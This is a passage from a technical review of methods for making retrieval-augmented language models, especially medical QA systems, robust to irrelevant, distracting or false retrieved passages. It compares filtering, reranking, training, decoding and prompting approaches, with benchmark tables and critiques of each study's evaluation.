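Kim and colleagues first had each model answer the question and give its reasoning without retrieved passages. They then searched with that answer instead of the question, because the evidence that settles a medical question may not resemble it. An answer that proposes a diagnosis contains names and findings missing from the question, so it can match passages that the question would not. The model then wrote its final answer from the original question and the new passages.

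This requires generating one extra answer per question. On the five exam benchmarks, changing only the query raised the average accuracy of conventional RAG from 56.0% to 58.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 66.7% to 68.4% for Llama-3.1-70B.

The typical error starts with a wrong first answer, which leads the search to the wrong passages. In the paediatric case described earlier, the model first guessed parvovirus, and the search missed the evidence for ehrlichiosis. A search based on the model's own answer probably also tends to return passages that agree with it, which would protect correct answers from flipping but make wrong ones harder to correct.

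### Searching for what separates two diagnoses

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Ruling Out to Rule In*, try to steer the search away from look-alike conditions. In their method, contrastive hypothesis retrieval, a language model reads the question and its answer options and writes two short descriptions. One, H⁺, describes the likely answer, and the other, H⁻, describes its most plausible rival. Each passage d then gets the score

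S(d) = sim(d, H⁺) − λ sim(d, H⁻),

where sim is cosine similarity and λ sets the size of the penalty, normally 1.

Suppose a general article on both conditions has a similarity of 0.80 to the likely diagnosis and 0.75 to the rival. A passage on a blood test that is abnormal only in the likely condition has similarities of 0.72 and 0.40. A search with H⁺ alone would rank the article first, but the contrastive scores are 0.05 for the article and 0.32 for the blood test. The formula favours passages about one condition and not the other, so it could also push down a direct comparison of the two, which may be exactly what a doctor wants.

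One test question described a patient with symptoms of Parkinson's disease who improved on an antiviral drug. The correct answer was amantadine, which also treats Parkinson's. Searching with H⁺ alone returned case reports that included Parkinson-like symptoms caused by medicines, and the model chose ribavirin, another antiviral. Subtracting the rival description, which concerned viral encephalitis, returned passages on amantadine's use in Parkinson's. The model then answered correctly, even though H⁺ had named a different drug, levodopa.

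A single model call of about 300 tokens produces both descriptions. HyDE, an older method that searches with several hypothetical answers, needed about eight calls and 2,900 tokens. Average accuracy across three medical benchmarks rose from 38.2% with standard RAG to 55.0% with contrastive retrieval for Llama-3-8B, from 53.0% to 61.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 60.9% to 68.1% for Gemma-2-9B.

These gains are hard to interpret because the main comparisons don't test the model without retrieval. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) measured Llama-3-8B's closed-book accuracy on MedQA at 60.0%. With contrastive retrieval, the same model scored between 50% and 56%, depending on the retriever and the penalty. The two teams scored answers differently, so these results are only roughly comparable, but contrastive retrieval may have recovered only part of the accuracy lost to retrieval. The method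 also used a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to write the descriptions, and a developer who can run that model could have it answer the questions directly.

The method fails when the two descriptions are nearly the same, because the subtraction then removes what the search was meant to find. The researchers traced about 23% of failures to this. They then made the penalty shrink as the descriptions became more similar, which raised Llama-3-8B's average from 55.0% to as much as 59.8%. Shrinking the penalty does not help if the model mistakes the rival for the answer, because the formula would then rank evidence for the correct diagnosis lower. This is worse than the ehrlichiosis case, where the search merely didn't target that evidence.

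### A better ranking

A reranker reads the question with each candidate passage, so the computation it needs grows with the number of candidates. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) reports that reranking contributed strongly to the performance of a system for a scientific facility. But, as an earlier section explained, the irrelevant passages that still rank highly after reranking tend to be more distracting.

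The order of the ranking steps can matter too. *MedCite* (2025) describes a system that finds sources for medical claims. For a claim about chlorotoxin, its embedding-based retriever returned a document about calitoxin, a different toxin. Word matching helps in such cases because the names differ. The final system used BM25, a word-matching method, to collect a long list of candidates and used embeddings only to order that list.

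No ranking can help if the collection lacks the answer. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) describes a question about the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which was not in the collection. The retriever returned earlier years' acts, and the language model sometimes presented their contents as the 2026 provisions. Further training of the language model helped with this error.

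### Grading passages

A filter can reject every passage, which a ranking cannot. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential filtering method called CRAG. It uses a small model, T5-large, to grade each retrieved passage from −1 to 1, then applies two thresholds to the grades to judge the search as a whole.

- If at least one passage scores above the upper threshold, the verdict is "correct". The system splits the passages into strips of a few sentences, grades the strips and keeps the relevant ones.
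- If every passage scores below the lower threshold, the verdict is "incorrect". The system discards them all and searches the web.
- Otherwise the verdict is "ambiguous", and the system combines the best strips with web results.

On PopQA, CRAG raised the accuracy of a Llama-2-7B model from 50.5% with standard RAG to 54.9%. Answering took 0.51 seconds per question instead of 0.36, not counting retrieval and data processing. Most of the benefit seems to have come from selecting strips, since accuracy fell to 49.8% without that step. Treating "incorrect" searches as "ambiguous" lowered accuracy only to 54.4%.

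The grader judged PopQA searches correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for ChatGPT. However, the positive examples in its training were passages from the Wikipedia article on the question's subject, so it could do well by checking whether the names matched. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that names affected the grader's scores more than other words did in nine examples. For science questions, which rarely name a person, the grader rated 88.3% of searches "ambiguous".

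A passage can match the name in a question without containing the answer. In Yalavarthi's test, the passages retrieved for questions about a person's religion were most often judged "correct", yet the system answered only 5% of those questions correctly. The accepted passages were probably about the right person but did not mention religion, which would make them distracting.

The fallback search can also lower overall accuracy. Adding a Wikipedia search for the ambiguous cases raised accuracy on those questions from 19.3% to 23.0%, but accuracy across all questions fell from 54.4% to 53.2%. Yalavarthi does not explain the fall, and each figure comes from a single run.

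Later systems make more detailed judgements or repeat the search. The scientific facility's system first handles simple failures with a check that uses less computation. It then searches again if less than half of the retrieved evidence is supported, for up to two more rounds. *MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines repeated searches with checks on the evidence and requires the model to ground its statements in retrieved documents. *MedJudgeRAG* organises the documents into a graph of linked facts and has the model judge the evidence for each answer option separately, which could catch a passage that concerns the question but doesn't help choose between the options.

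A system can also use the answering model's uncertainty to choose passages, which is the idea behind entropy-guided citation selection, a 2026 method. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If a model gives four options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the entropy is 1.85 bits. If adding a passage changes these to 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the entropy falls to 0.85 bits. The simplest entropy-based selector would prefer passages that cause large falls, and would need an extra model run for each passage. But the entropy is the same whichever option gets the 85%, so the selector would rate a passage that makes the model confidently wrong as highly as one that makes it confidently right.

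### A filter trained on expert labels

Kim and colleagues trained their filter on medical judgements instead of name matches. Their experts had labelled 3,200 passages, 16 for each of 200 questions. Kim and colleagues used these to train Llama-3.1-8B to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a passage contained supporting evidence. For each new question, the filter checked the top 256 passages, and up to 32 accepted passages went into the prompt. If it accepted none, the model answered without passages.

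This table shows average accuracy on the exam benchmarks for the improved pipeline, which combines the filter with the closed-book answer as the query.

| Model | Closed-book (%) | Conventional RAG (%) | Improved RAG (%) | Improved vs closed-book (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 | +3.1 |
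| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | −1.0 |

The improved pipeline beat conventional RAG for all nine models, but the two strongest still did slightly better without retrieval. For GPT-5.4, that difference could be due to chance. On the JAMA cases, the pipeline raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 80.4% with conventional RAG to 84.4%, still a point below its accuracy without retrieval. The other three models tested on these cases scored 2 to 5 points higher with the pipeline than without retrieval.

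The filter accounts for less of the improvement than the query does. Adding the filter alone to conventional RAG raised accuracy by 1.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3 points for Llama-3.1-70B.

Experts also checked the passages for 27 of the JAMA cases run with Llama-3.1-8B. The share of relevant passages among the top eight rose from 41.7% to 53.7%. But the number of cases with no relevant passage went from five to six, which fits the idea that the new query fails when the first guess is wrong. Of the passages the model cited, 36.3% still did not contain the needed facts, down from 51.0% with conventional RAG.

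### What a stricter filter loses

The filter's F1 score against the expert labels was 0.62. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted passages that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant passages that are accepted). Accepting every passage would have scored about 0.36. Without this training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.52 and GPT-4o scored 0.44, so a small trained filter again beat a larger general model.

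A score of 0.62 could mean that the filter finds 82% of the relevant passages and half of those it accepts are irrelevant, or that it finds about half of the relevant passages and about 82% of those it accepts are relevant. These two filters would harm answers in different ways, and a developer can usually move from one towards the other by changing the acceptance threshold.

In this example with invented numbers, a search returns ten passages for each of 100 questions. Two of the ten contain needed evidence, three are distracting and five are unrelated. The filter scores each passage from 0 to 1.

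| Threshold | Needed passages kept (of 200) | Distracting passages kept (of 300) | Unrelated passages kept (of 500) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 300 | 500 | 20 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 180 | 180 | 50 | 44 | 90 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 80 | 10 | 59 | 65 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 0.53 |

Unrelated passages are the easiest to remove, but they usually do the least harm. Distracting passages are harder to reject because they resemble the needed ones. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 removes 160 more distracting passages but also 100 needed ones.

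Losing needed passages matters more when an answer depends on several facts. If each of the 100 questions needs two passages, and the filter keeps or drops each one independently, a threshold of 0.3 keeps both for about 81 questions and neither for one. A threshold of 0.5 keeps both for about 42 and neither for about 12, and a threshold of 0.8 keeps both for about 16 and neither for about 36.

The best filtering threshold therefore depends on what the model already knows. A strong model can often answer general medical questions without the useful passages a strict filter removes, so a strict filter may suit it. But no model can answer questions about a hospital's own protocols from memory, so a looser filter is probably safer for those.

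Some of Kim and colleagues' results may show this kind of loss, though either of the drops below could also be chance. With the filter alone, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 64.2% to 60.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a general benchmark, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 26.0% to 23.2% on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions.

Developers could easily miss such losses. As *Re:CAP* (2026) points out, common evaluation tools score how faithful an answer is to the passages the model received, and how relevant those passages are. An answer can score well on both and still be incomplete because a necessary passage never reached the model. A stricter filter could improve these scores while making answers worse.

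### Why false passages get through

A relevance filter can accept a false passage because a passage can be relevant without being true. The invented web page that recommends 800 mg of Advil as a first dose names the right drug and directly answers a question about dosing, so it looks like the passages the filter was trained to accept. A true passage that discusses several doses with caveats might score lower. A grader that mainly matches names would also score the page about the same whether it said "200 mg" or "800 mg."

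Kim and colleagues' experts could avoid this error because they compared each passage with facts already known to belong in a good answer. The filter receives only the question and the passage when it runs. To reject the false dose, it would have to rely on what it learned in training or on another source. But a filter that rejects whatever contradicts its training would also reject a new guideline that corrects an old one, and such updates are one of the main reasons for using retrieval.

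A filter that grades passages one at a time cannot detect conflicts between them, though comparing the passages with each other can. The filter would accept two contradictory abstracts if each addressed the question. It can also accept outdated advice that addresses the question, unless it checks when the advice applied.

### Removing one sentence

Irrelevant material can also appear in the question itself. Hong and colleagues added one distracting sentence to medical exam questions. In one question, the patient's aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells, two kinds of abnormal blood cell. Their method, EXCISE, is designed to find and block such a sentence when it hasn't been identified in advance.

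1. The model reads the whole question once. The system records the margin m, which is the logit of its preferred option minus that of the runner-up.
2. The system runs the question again for each sentence of the case, blocking the model's attention to that sentence. The sentence's influence is m minus the new margin between the same two options. The most influential sentence becomes the candidate for removal.
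3. The model reads each sentence alone and, separately, the rest of the case without it. The system compares the internal representations from the two readings using cosine similarity, after removing a component that all sentences share. It then calculates how many standard deviations a sentence's similarity falls below the average for the others.
4. If the candidate is far enough below the average, the system takes the answer from the run that blocked it. Otherwise, the original answer stands.

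For example, suppose the model scores teardrop cells 2.0 logits above smudge cells, and blocking the parrot sentence puts smudge cells ahead by 1.0. The sentence's influence is 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0. If its similarity to the rest of the case is 0.2, while the other sentences average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is three standard deviations below average. With a threshold of one, the system blocks it.

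A case with n sentences needs 3n + 1 passes through the model, so one with eight sentences needs 25. On the test questions, this took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.04. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | With distractor | Same, with EXCISE | Without distractor | Same, with EXCISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 56.4 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.7 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 59.6 |
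| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B | 37.7 | 59.2 | 63.0 | 61.5 |

EXCISE raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.8 points when a distractor sentence was present and lowered it by 1.5 to 2.1 points when there was none. It therefore raises overall accuracy if more than about 7% to 11% of questions contain a distractor. But the researchers had chosen distractors that were especially misleading to another model. On an existing benchmark with milder distractors, Llama-3.1-8B gained only 5.0 points, so more than about 30% of questions would need to contain one for EXCISE to raise overall accuracy.

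The comparison in step 3 prevents most of the accuracy loss on clean questions. Without it, EXCISE lowered accuracy on them by 8 to 10 points, because the most influential sentence in a clean question is often a key clinical finding.

Hong and colleagues also tested the attention-head approach from an earlier section, switching off a fixed set of heads linked to distraction. Across four models, this raised accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8% when the added sentence suggested a wrong option, but lowered it from 78.5% to 32.9% when the sentence suggested the correct one. Instead of ignoring the sentence, the models had started to avoid the option it suggested, whether or not it was correct. This would be a serious fault in a system meant to use good passages. Blocking the sentence itself gave about 65% accuracy in both cases.

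EXCISE works on multiple-choice questions with at least three sentences of case description, and only if the developer has access to the model's internal calculations. It is meant for irrelevant remarks, and Hong and colleagues state that false medical claims are outside its scope because they need fact-checking. The researchers did not test it on retrieved passages. A passage about trials of 400 mg ibuprofen would fit a question about ibuprofen well, so it might not stand out enough for EXCISE to block it. In the tests, EXCISE was least likely to recognise distractors about other people, such as a relative's medical history, possibly because they resemble the patient's own history.

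## Can a model be trained or prompted to ignore bad passages?

Filters let some bad passages through, so the model that writes the answer has to handle them. Developers can train it on examples that contain bad passages, change how it chooses words from its scores (decoding), or change the prompt. Any of these methods can also make the model ignore useful passages. A model that ignored every passage would never let a bad one turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but it also couldn't use a good one to correct a mistake.

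### Mixing good and bad passages in training

Li and colleagues used more than 200,000 examples to train models to ignore irrelevant context. In 2023, Yoran and colleagues showed that far fewer could be enough. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, pairing each question with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability. The target was always the correct answer, so the model had to learn to use the passage when it helped and rely on its memory when it didn't. They also trained similar models on two sets of questions that need several searches.

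Random passages lowered the untrained model's score by more than 10 points on average. The trained model scored about as well with random passages in the prompt as a model trained and tested without retrieval. Including bad passages in the training data helped mainly when the prompt contained random passages. Compared with training on top search results alone, training on the mixture raised the score by 3.2 points with random passages, but by only 0.4 with low-ranked passages and 0.2 with top results.

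The team also dropped Natural Questions items that a stronger model, GPT-3, got wrong. If neither the passage nor the model's memory contains the answer, training the model to answer anyway teaches it to guess.

### Training on the most distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues used their distracting-effect scores to build harder training data. They made three versions of a training set from 800 Natural Questions questions, each paired with five passages in random order. One version used the top five search results, and another the top five after reranking. In the "hard" version, half of the questions had one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones the team could find or generate, and the other half had five distracting passages and no answer.

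The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B after each kind of training, in percent.

| Test questions | Answer in the passages? | Untrained | Search results | Reranked results | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 12.8 | 21.0 | 19.9 | 32.0 |
| Natural Questions | Yes | 56.7 | 62.4 | 63.2 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | No | 8.7 | 16.6 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| PopQA | Yes | 61.3 | 73.2 | 75.1 | 71.2 |
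| TriviaQA | No | 39.8 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 68.9 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 86.4 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| WebQuestions | No | 19.0 | 28.4 | 30.4 | 36.8 |
| WebQuestions | Yes | 53.8 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 59.7 |

Hard training scored higher than both ordinary kinds on every dataset when the passages lacked the answer, but up to 3.9 points lower than ordinary training when they contained it. The better choice depends on how often the retriever finds the answer. Based on the Natural Questions figures, hard training does better than training on reranked results as long as no more than about 78% of prompts contain the answer. For PopQA, the threshold is 48%.

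Ordinary training can make a small model easier to distract. On Natural Questions, when the retrieved passages didn't contain the answer, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 15.2% to 13.3% after training on search results and to 11.5% after training on reranked results. Training on highly distracting passages raised it to 21.4%.

These gains can't be converted into flip rates without closed-book scores for the same questions. Accuracy also doesn't show whether wrong answers replaced some abstentions while right answers increased. This could well have happened, because half of the hard examples required an answer that no passage contained.

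### Teaching the model to label passages

Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RbFT*, add a second training task. In the first, "utility extraction", the model must answer correctly despite bad passages, as in the earlier work. In the second, "defects detection", it labels each document as helpful, possibly relevant but unhelpful, irrelevant, or incorrect. For both tasks, training maximises

Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x),

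where x is the prompt and y is the target text, either the answer or the labels. In other words, it makes each token of the target more likely given the prompt and the tokens before it.

The team trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 18,000 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They randomly replaced retrieved documents with distracting ones ranked below 50th, unrelated ones, or misleading ones. They made the misleading documents by having Llama-3.2-3B invent a wrong answer and rewrite the originals to support it. The table gives the share of that model's answers that exactly matched the reference. Before training, it scored 26.5% without retrieved documents.

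| Passages in the prompt | Standard RAG (%) | RbFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original search results | 43.8 | 48.4 |
| About 40% replaced with misleading ones | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| All distracting | 16.9 | 31.1 |
| All unrelated | 7.1 | 28.2 |
| All misleading | 9.0 | 33.8 |

Answering took about 0.2 seconds with or without this training. The improvement is large, but part of it may have little to do with resisting bad passages. Given only misleading passages, the trained model still scored 7 points higher than the untrained model did with no passages. Training on the same three datasets probably taught it the short answer format that scores well under exact matching. Testing the trained model with no passages would show how much of the gain this explains.

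The trained model also did better with misleading passages than with unrelated ones. The rewritten documents kept many true details, which may have helped it recall the right answer. It may also have learned to recognise the rewriting, since the same small model produced the false documents for training and testing. If so, it would do less well when a real web page gives a false dose.

*ARMOR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model first learns from worked examples to split a question into sub-questions. For each one, it decides whether to search, labels any documents it gets and writes a partial answer. During reinforcement learning, each skill has its own reward.

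- For searching, the model earns 1 if it searches when its closed-book answer is wrong, and −1 if it doesn't. When its closed-book answer is right, it earns 0.5 for not searching and −0.5 for searching anyway.
- For labelling, it sorts documents into golden, inconsequential and irrelevant. The reward is tanh(6m), where m is the probability of the correct label minus that of the likeliest wrong one. Probabilities of 60% and 30% give m = 0.3 and a reward of 0.95.
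- For answering, another language model scores correctness, and the score is rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Each training round works on one skill, and a scheduler favours skills whose rewards have been changing most. Choosing skills at random instead lowered Qwen-3-1.7B's average correctness from 63.9% to 48.1%, below the 52.2% it had reached from the worked examples alone.

Standard RAG scored 38.9% with the same model. The paper reports a 38.8% relative improvement, or 17.9 points, over "the strongest baseline", IRCoT. However, Chain-of-Note scored higher than IRCoT on correctness in the same comparison, and the lead over Chain-of-Note is 14.7 points.

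The lead was also much smaller on HotpotQA, a dataset that ARMOR had not trained on. ARMOR beat IRCoT there by 2.3 points with Qwen-3-1.7B and by 6.8 with Llama-3.2-3B. The Qwen results on HotpotQA also appear to contain a mistake, because the exact-match score (58.0%) is higher than the F1 score (54.9%). F1 gives full credit for an exact match and partial credit for shared words, so it should never be the lower of the two.

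In a test with five documents per search, ARMOR still scored 69% when 80% of the documents were noise. When all of them were noise, it did about as well as answering directly, or better. But its labels have no category for false documents, and a false document that directly answers the question could easily be labeled golden. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their general-knowledge tests may overstate how well the method would work in high-stakes settings such as healthcare, where they say it still needs testing.

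### Is filtering inside the model inherently hard?

Liu, Lin and Liu (2024) argue in *How Much Can RAG Help the Reasoning of LLM?* that training of this kind has a built-in limit. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much reasoning it can do before writing the next token. A good document saves some of that reasoning by supplying an intermediate result. But separating useful text from noise also takes reasoning, so retrieval helps less, or even hurts if the sorting takes more reasoning than the document saves. The argument assumes that extracting a fact from a document takes fewer layers than working it out.

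Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, develop this into two claims. The first is that small retrievers and rerankers can't filter out all noise. Their example is "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" To judge whether "exhausted" is relevant, a model must connect it to Bob and Bob to the question, but attention compares tokens only two at a time. Citing earlier theoretical work, they argue that handling such three-way relations requires a model whose depth, width or numerical precision grows as a power of the text's length.

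We can infer little about texts of ordinary length from a growth rate like this. In the example, one layer could attach "Bob" to "exhausted" and the next could compare the result with the question. Even according to the paper, a model the size of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, should be able to do this in theory.

The other claim is that fine-tuning a large model is still a poor way to filter out irrelevant tokens. The attention score between tokens i and j is xᵢᵀWxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ represent the tokens and W is a matrix of learned weights. Fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, which adds xᵢᵀΔWxⱼ to the score. An ideal filter would cut the attention on irrelevant tokens to zero and leave the proportions among relevant tokens unchanged.

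Those proportions depend on differences between scores. If two relevant tokens score 2 and 1, the first gets e (about 2.7) times as much attention as the second. If fine-tuning raises the second score by 1 and leaves the first unchanged, they get equal attention. To keep attention within a fraction ε of the ideal, the amounts added to relevant tokens' scores can differ by at most about ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is 0.11 for ε = 10%. But the amounts added to irrelevant tokens' scores must be strongly negative. Liu and colleagues argue that one linear adjustment can't easily meet both requirements.

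The proposed remedy passes the added amount through a curve that is steep near zero and then flattens. With a scale setting of 5, additions of 1.5 and 3 become 4.5 and 5.0, so relevant tokens receive similar amounts, while −1.5 becomes −4.5. This reportedly improved robustness on several benchmarks.

The theorem covers only a single attention head and assumes that the model's original attention to relevant text is the best possible. Liu and colleagues agree that it would be ideal for one head to filter passages and another to read them. They rule this out because they judge that fine-tuning can't change existing heads that much without damaging other abilities, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The head-blocking experiments described earlier suggest that heads already divide some of this work.

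The argument is that a model can't filter out noise without reading less well, so the gains from training don't refute it. Hard training did make reading worse, by up to 3.9 points. In *RbFT*, a version that saw bad documents only in the labelling task scored 49.7% on the original search results with Llama, compared with 48.4% for the full method. With Qwen, the difference was only 0.1 points. Small losses like these fit the theory, but they could also come from the mix of training examples. The argument applies least to ARMOR, which writes out its labels before answering. According to the 2024 paper, writing out steps lets a model reason beyond its fixed depth.

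### Turning the passages' influence up or down

Decoding methods leave the model's weights alone and adjust its scores as it writes. Context-aware decoding, introduced in 2023, runs the model with and without the passages for every token and combines the logits:

z = (1 + α) z_with − α z_without.

This equals z_with + α(z_with − z_without), which multiplies the change the passages made by 1 + α. The method was meant for models that ignore their documents and repeat outdated or mistaken information learned in training.

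The table uses two invented cases, with α set to 1. The first reuses the false passage from the earlier section on how a passage displaces an answer. In the second, the model's memorized dose is out of date and the passage gives the correct new one.

| Case | Answer | Logit without passage | Logit with passage | Combined logit | Probability with passage | Probability after combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
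| False passage | Right | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 31% | 4% |
| False passage | Wrong | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 69% | 96% |
| True update | Right (new dose) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 43% | 80% |
| True update | Wrong (old dose) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 57% | 20% |

The method corrects the second answer but makes the error in the first almost certain. A negative α reverses this. At −0.5, the right answer is more likely in the first case, but so is the old dose in the second. The formula can shift an answer towards the passage or towards memory, but it can't determine which is right.

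*FIDES* (June 2026) varies α from token to token. It measures how much the passages change the model's next-token probabilities (O) and its internal representations (S), and how much its prediction changes between the middle and final layers (N). Then

α = 1.5 × (0.5 O + 0.3 S + 0.2 N),

with a minimum of 0.1. On one test set, α averaged 0.84 for words in the answer and 0.25 for function words such as "the".

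In the PopQA test described earlier, 50% random documents lowered ordinary RAG's score by 12.8 points, context-aware decoding's by 14.1 and FIDES's by 5.7. The paper's explanation is that FIDES detects the lack of a real conflict and falls back on the model's memory. The formula doesn't support this. Ordinary RAG corresponds to α = 0, and α in FIDES never goes below 0.1, so FIDES always gives the passages more influence than ordinary RAG does. It may instead have strengthened the effect of the useful documents still in the prompt, without overdoing it as context-aware decoding did with its fixed α of 1.5.

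For the paper's main tests, the researchers chose questions that the model could answer confidently from memory, changed the answer in the passage to a false one, and counted it as a success when the model gave the false answer. Most of these successes would count here as harmful flips. On PopQA, LLaMA3-8B gave the false answer 72.9% of the time with ordinary RAG, 84.1% with context-aware decoding and 90.6% with FIDES. The paper acknowledges that FIDES can follow wrong evidence and does not check facts. FIDES also takes about twice as much computation as ordinary RAG.

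### Prompts that show the model what to reject

A developer who can't retrain a model or see its logits can still change the prompt. As an earlier section described, telling a model it could use its own knowledge made it much less likely to repeat a false sentence. In the 2026 conference paper *Noise, Distraction, and Mitigation*, Rahat, Safowan and colleagues used worked examples instead. They tested a medical model, MMed-Llama-3-8B, on 500 PubMedQA questions, with 61,249 other abstracts to search. The examples demonstrated how to reject contradictory evidence, recognise a passage that held the answer, and reply only "yes", "no" or "maybe".

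| Passages in the prompt | Plain prompt (%) | With worked examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | – |
| Gold abstract | 68.8 | – |
| 1 retrieved abstract | 42.6 | 54.0 |
| 5 retrieved abstracts | 20.8 | 59.6 |
| 8 retrieved abstracts | 17.6 | – |

The paper's abstract describes a fall from a "baseline" of 68.8%, which included the gold abstract, to 17.6%. Compared with the closed-book score of 27.0%, one retrieved abstract raised accuracy by almost 16 points.

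Much of the later fall in accuracy came from replies that couldn't be parsed for scoring. These made up 59.6% of all replies with eight abstracts and 26.2% with none (closed-book). Among the replies that could be parsed, accuracy was about 44% with eight abstracts and 37% closed-book. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different questions, but it suggests that the extra abstracts mainly disrupted the format of the replies. The worked examples also taught the format, so it is unclear how much they improved the model's judgement of evidence without closed-book and gold-abstract runs using the new prompt.

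Worked examples can also make models less accurate. Yoran and colleagues tested models on questions that came with retrieved passages, and the models did worse when the worked examples included passages too. When both the examples and the question came with the top search result, scores were more than 2 points lower on average than with passage-free examples. The researchers think the examples with passages encouraged the models to rely too much on irrelevant text. Those examples showed passages being used, while the ones from Rahat and colleagues also showed how to reject a passage, which may explain the different outcomes.

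### Putting passages inside the reasoning

Reasoning models can notice and correct mistakes in their own reasoning. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, try to use this ability against bad passages. Their method, Passage Injection, places the passages and an instruction on how to use them at the start of the reasoning trace instead of putting the passages in the user's prompt. The model then continues the trace as if it had written that part itself.

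As a control, the team put only the instruction in the trace and left the passages in the prompt. The table shows F1 scores averaged across four question sets, with the top five results from BM25.

| Model | Closed-book | Passages in prompt | Instruction in trace | Passages and instruction in trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.4 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.9 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
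| Qwen3-32B | 31.5 | 40.6 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 43.8 |

For the two smaller models, the instruction alone produced more than three-quarters of the gain. Moving the passages mattered most for Qwen3-32B, which did slightly worse with the instruction alone. The DeepSeek model gained little from either change. The researchers suggest that it is worse at correcting itself because it learned to reason by imitating another model.

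On one dataset, ComplexWebQuestions, Qwen3-8B scored 38.2 without retrieval, 31.7 with ordinary retrieval and 40.0 with Passage Injection. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 41.8 to 34.7 with ordinary retrieval, and Passage Injection brought it back to 41.5. The method also beat ordinary retrieval in nearly all tests with random or false passages. It works only if the developer can write into the model's reasoning trace, so it suits open models best.

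### When the passage is right and memory is wrong

A model taught to resist bad passages could also reject correct new information, as could a filter that relies only on what it learned in training. The table shows whether each study's main tests could detect this problem, and whether they included kinds of bad passage absent from the method's training.

| Method | Bad passages in training | Bad passages in the main tests | Correct passages that contradict memory |
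|---|---|---|---|
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | Low-ranked, random | Same kinds | Not tested separately |
| Hard distracting passages | Retrieved and generated | Same kinds, new question sets | Not tested separately |
| RbFT | Distracting, unrelated, misleading | Same kinds | Not tested separately |
| ARMOR | Ordinary search results | Search results and added noise | Not tested separately |
| FIDES | None | Random, false | Only false passages contradicted memory |
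| Worked examples | None | Retrieved abstracts | Not tested separately |
| Passage Injection | None | Random, false | Gold passages, not split by closed-book answer |

In these tests, none of the four trained methods was given a clearly new kind of bad passage, so their results may be optimistic. The last three methods involve no training, so they can't have learned the quirks of a training set. But Rahat and colleagues based their worked examples on errors from the test questions and adjusted the prompt in response to the model's replies, so their result may be optimistic too.

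The risk of rejecting good evidence seems greatest for RbFT. A model can spot an "incorrect" document only by comparing it with its memory or with other documents, and relying on memory would lead it to reject a new guideline. RbFT's higher score on the original search results shows that it still used good passages in general, but that average could hide losses on the few questions where a good passage corrected the model. Passage Injection did about as well as ordinary RAG when given only gold passages, but its average could hide the same losses. FIDES, by contrast, would probably accept both a new guideline and a false web page.

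The 317 changes in official advice described earlier would make a good test. With a successful method, models would follow outdated documents less often but still follow up-to-date ones almost every time.

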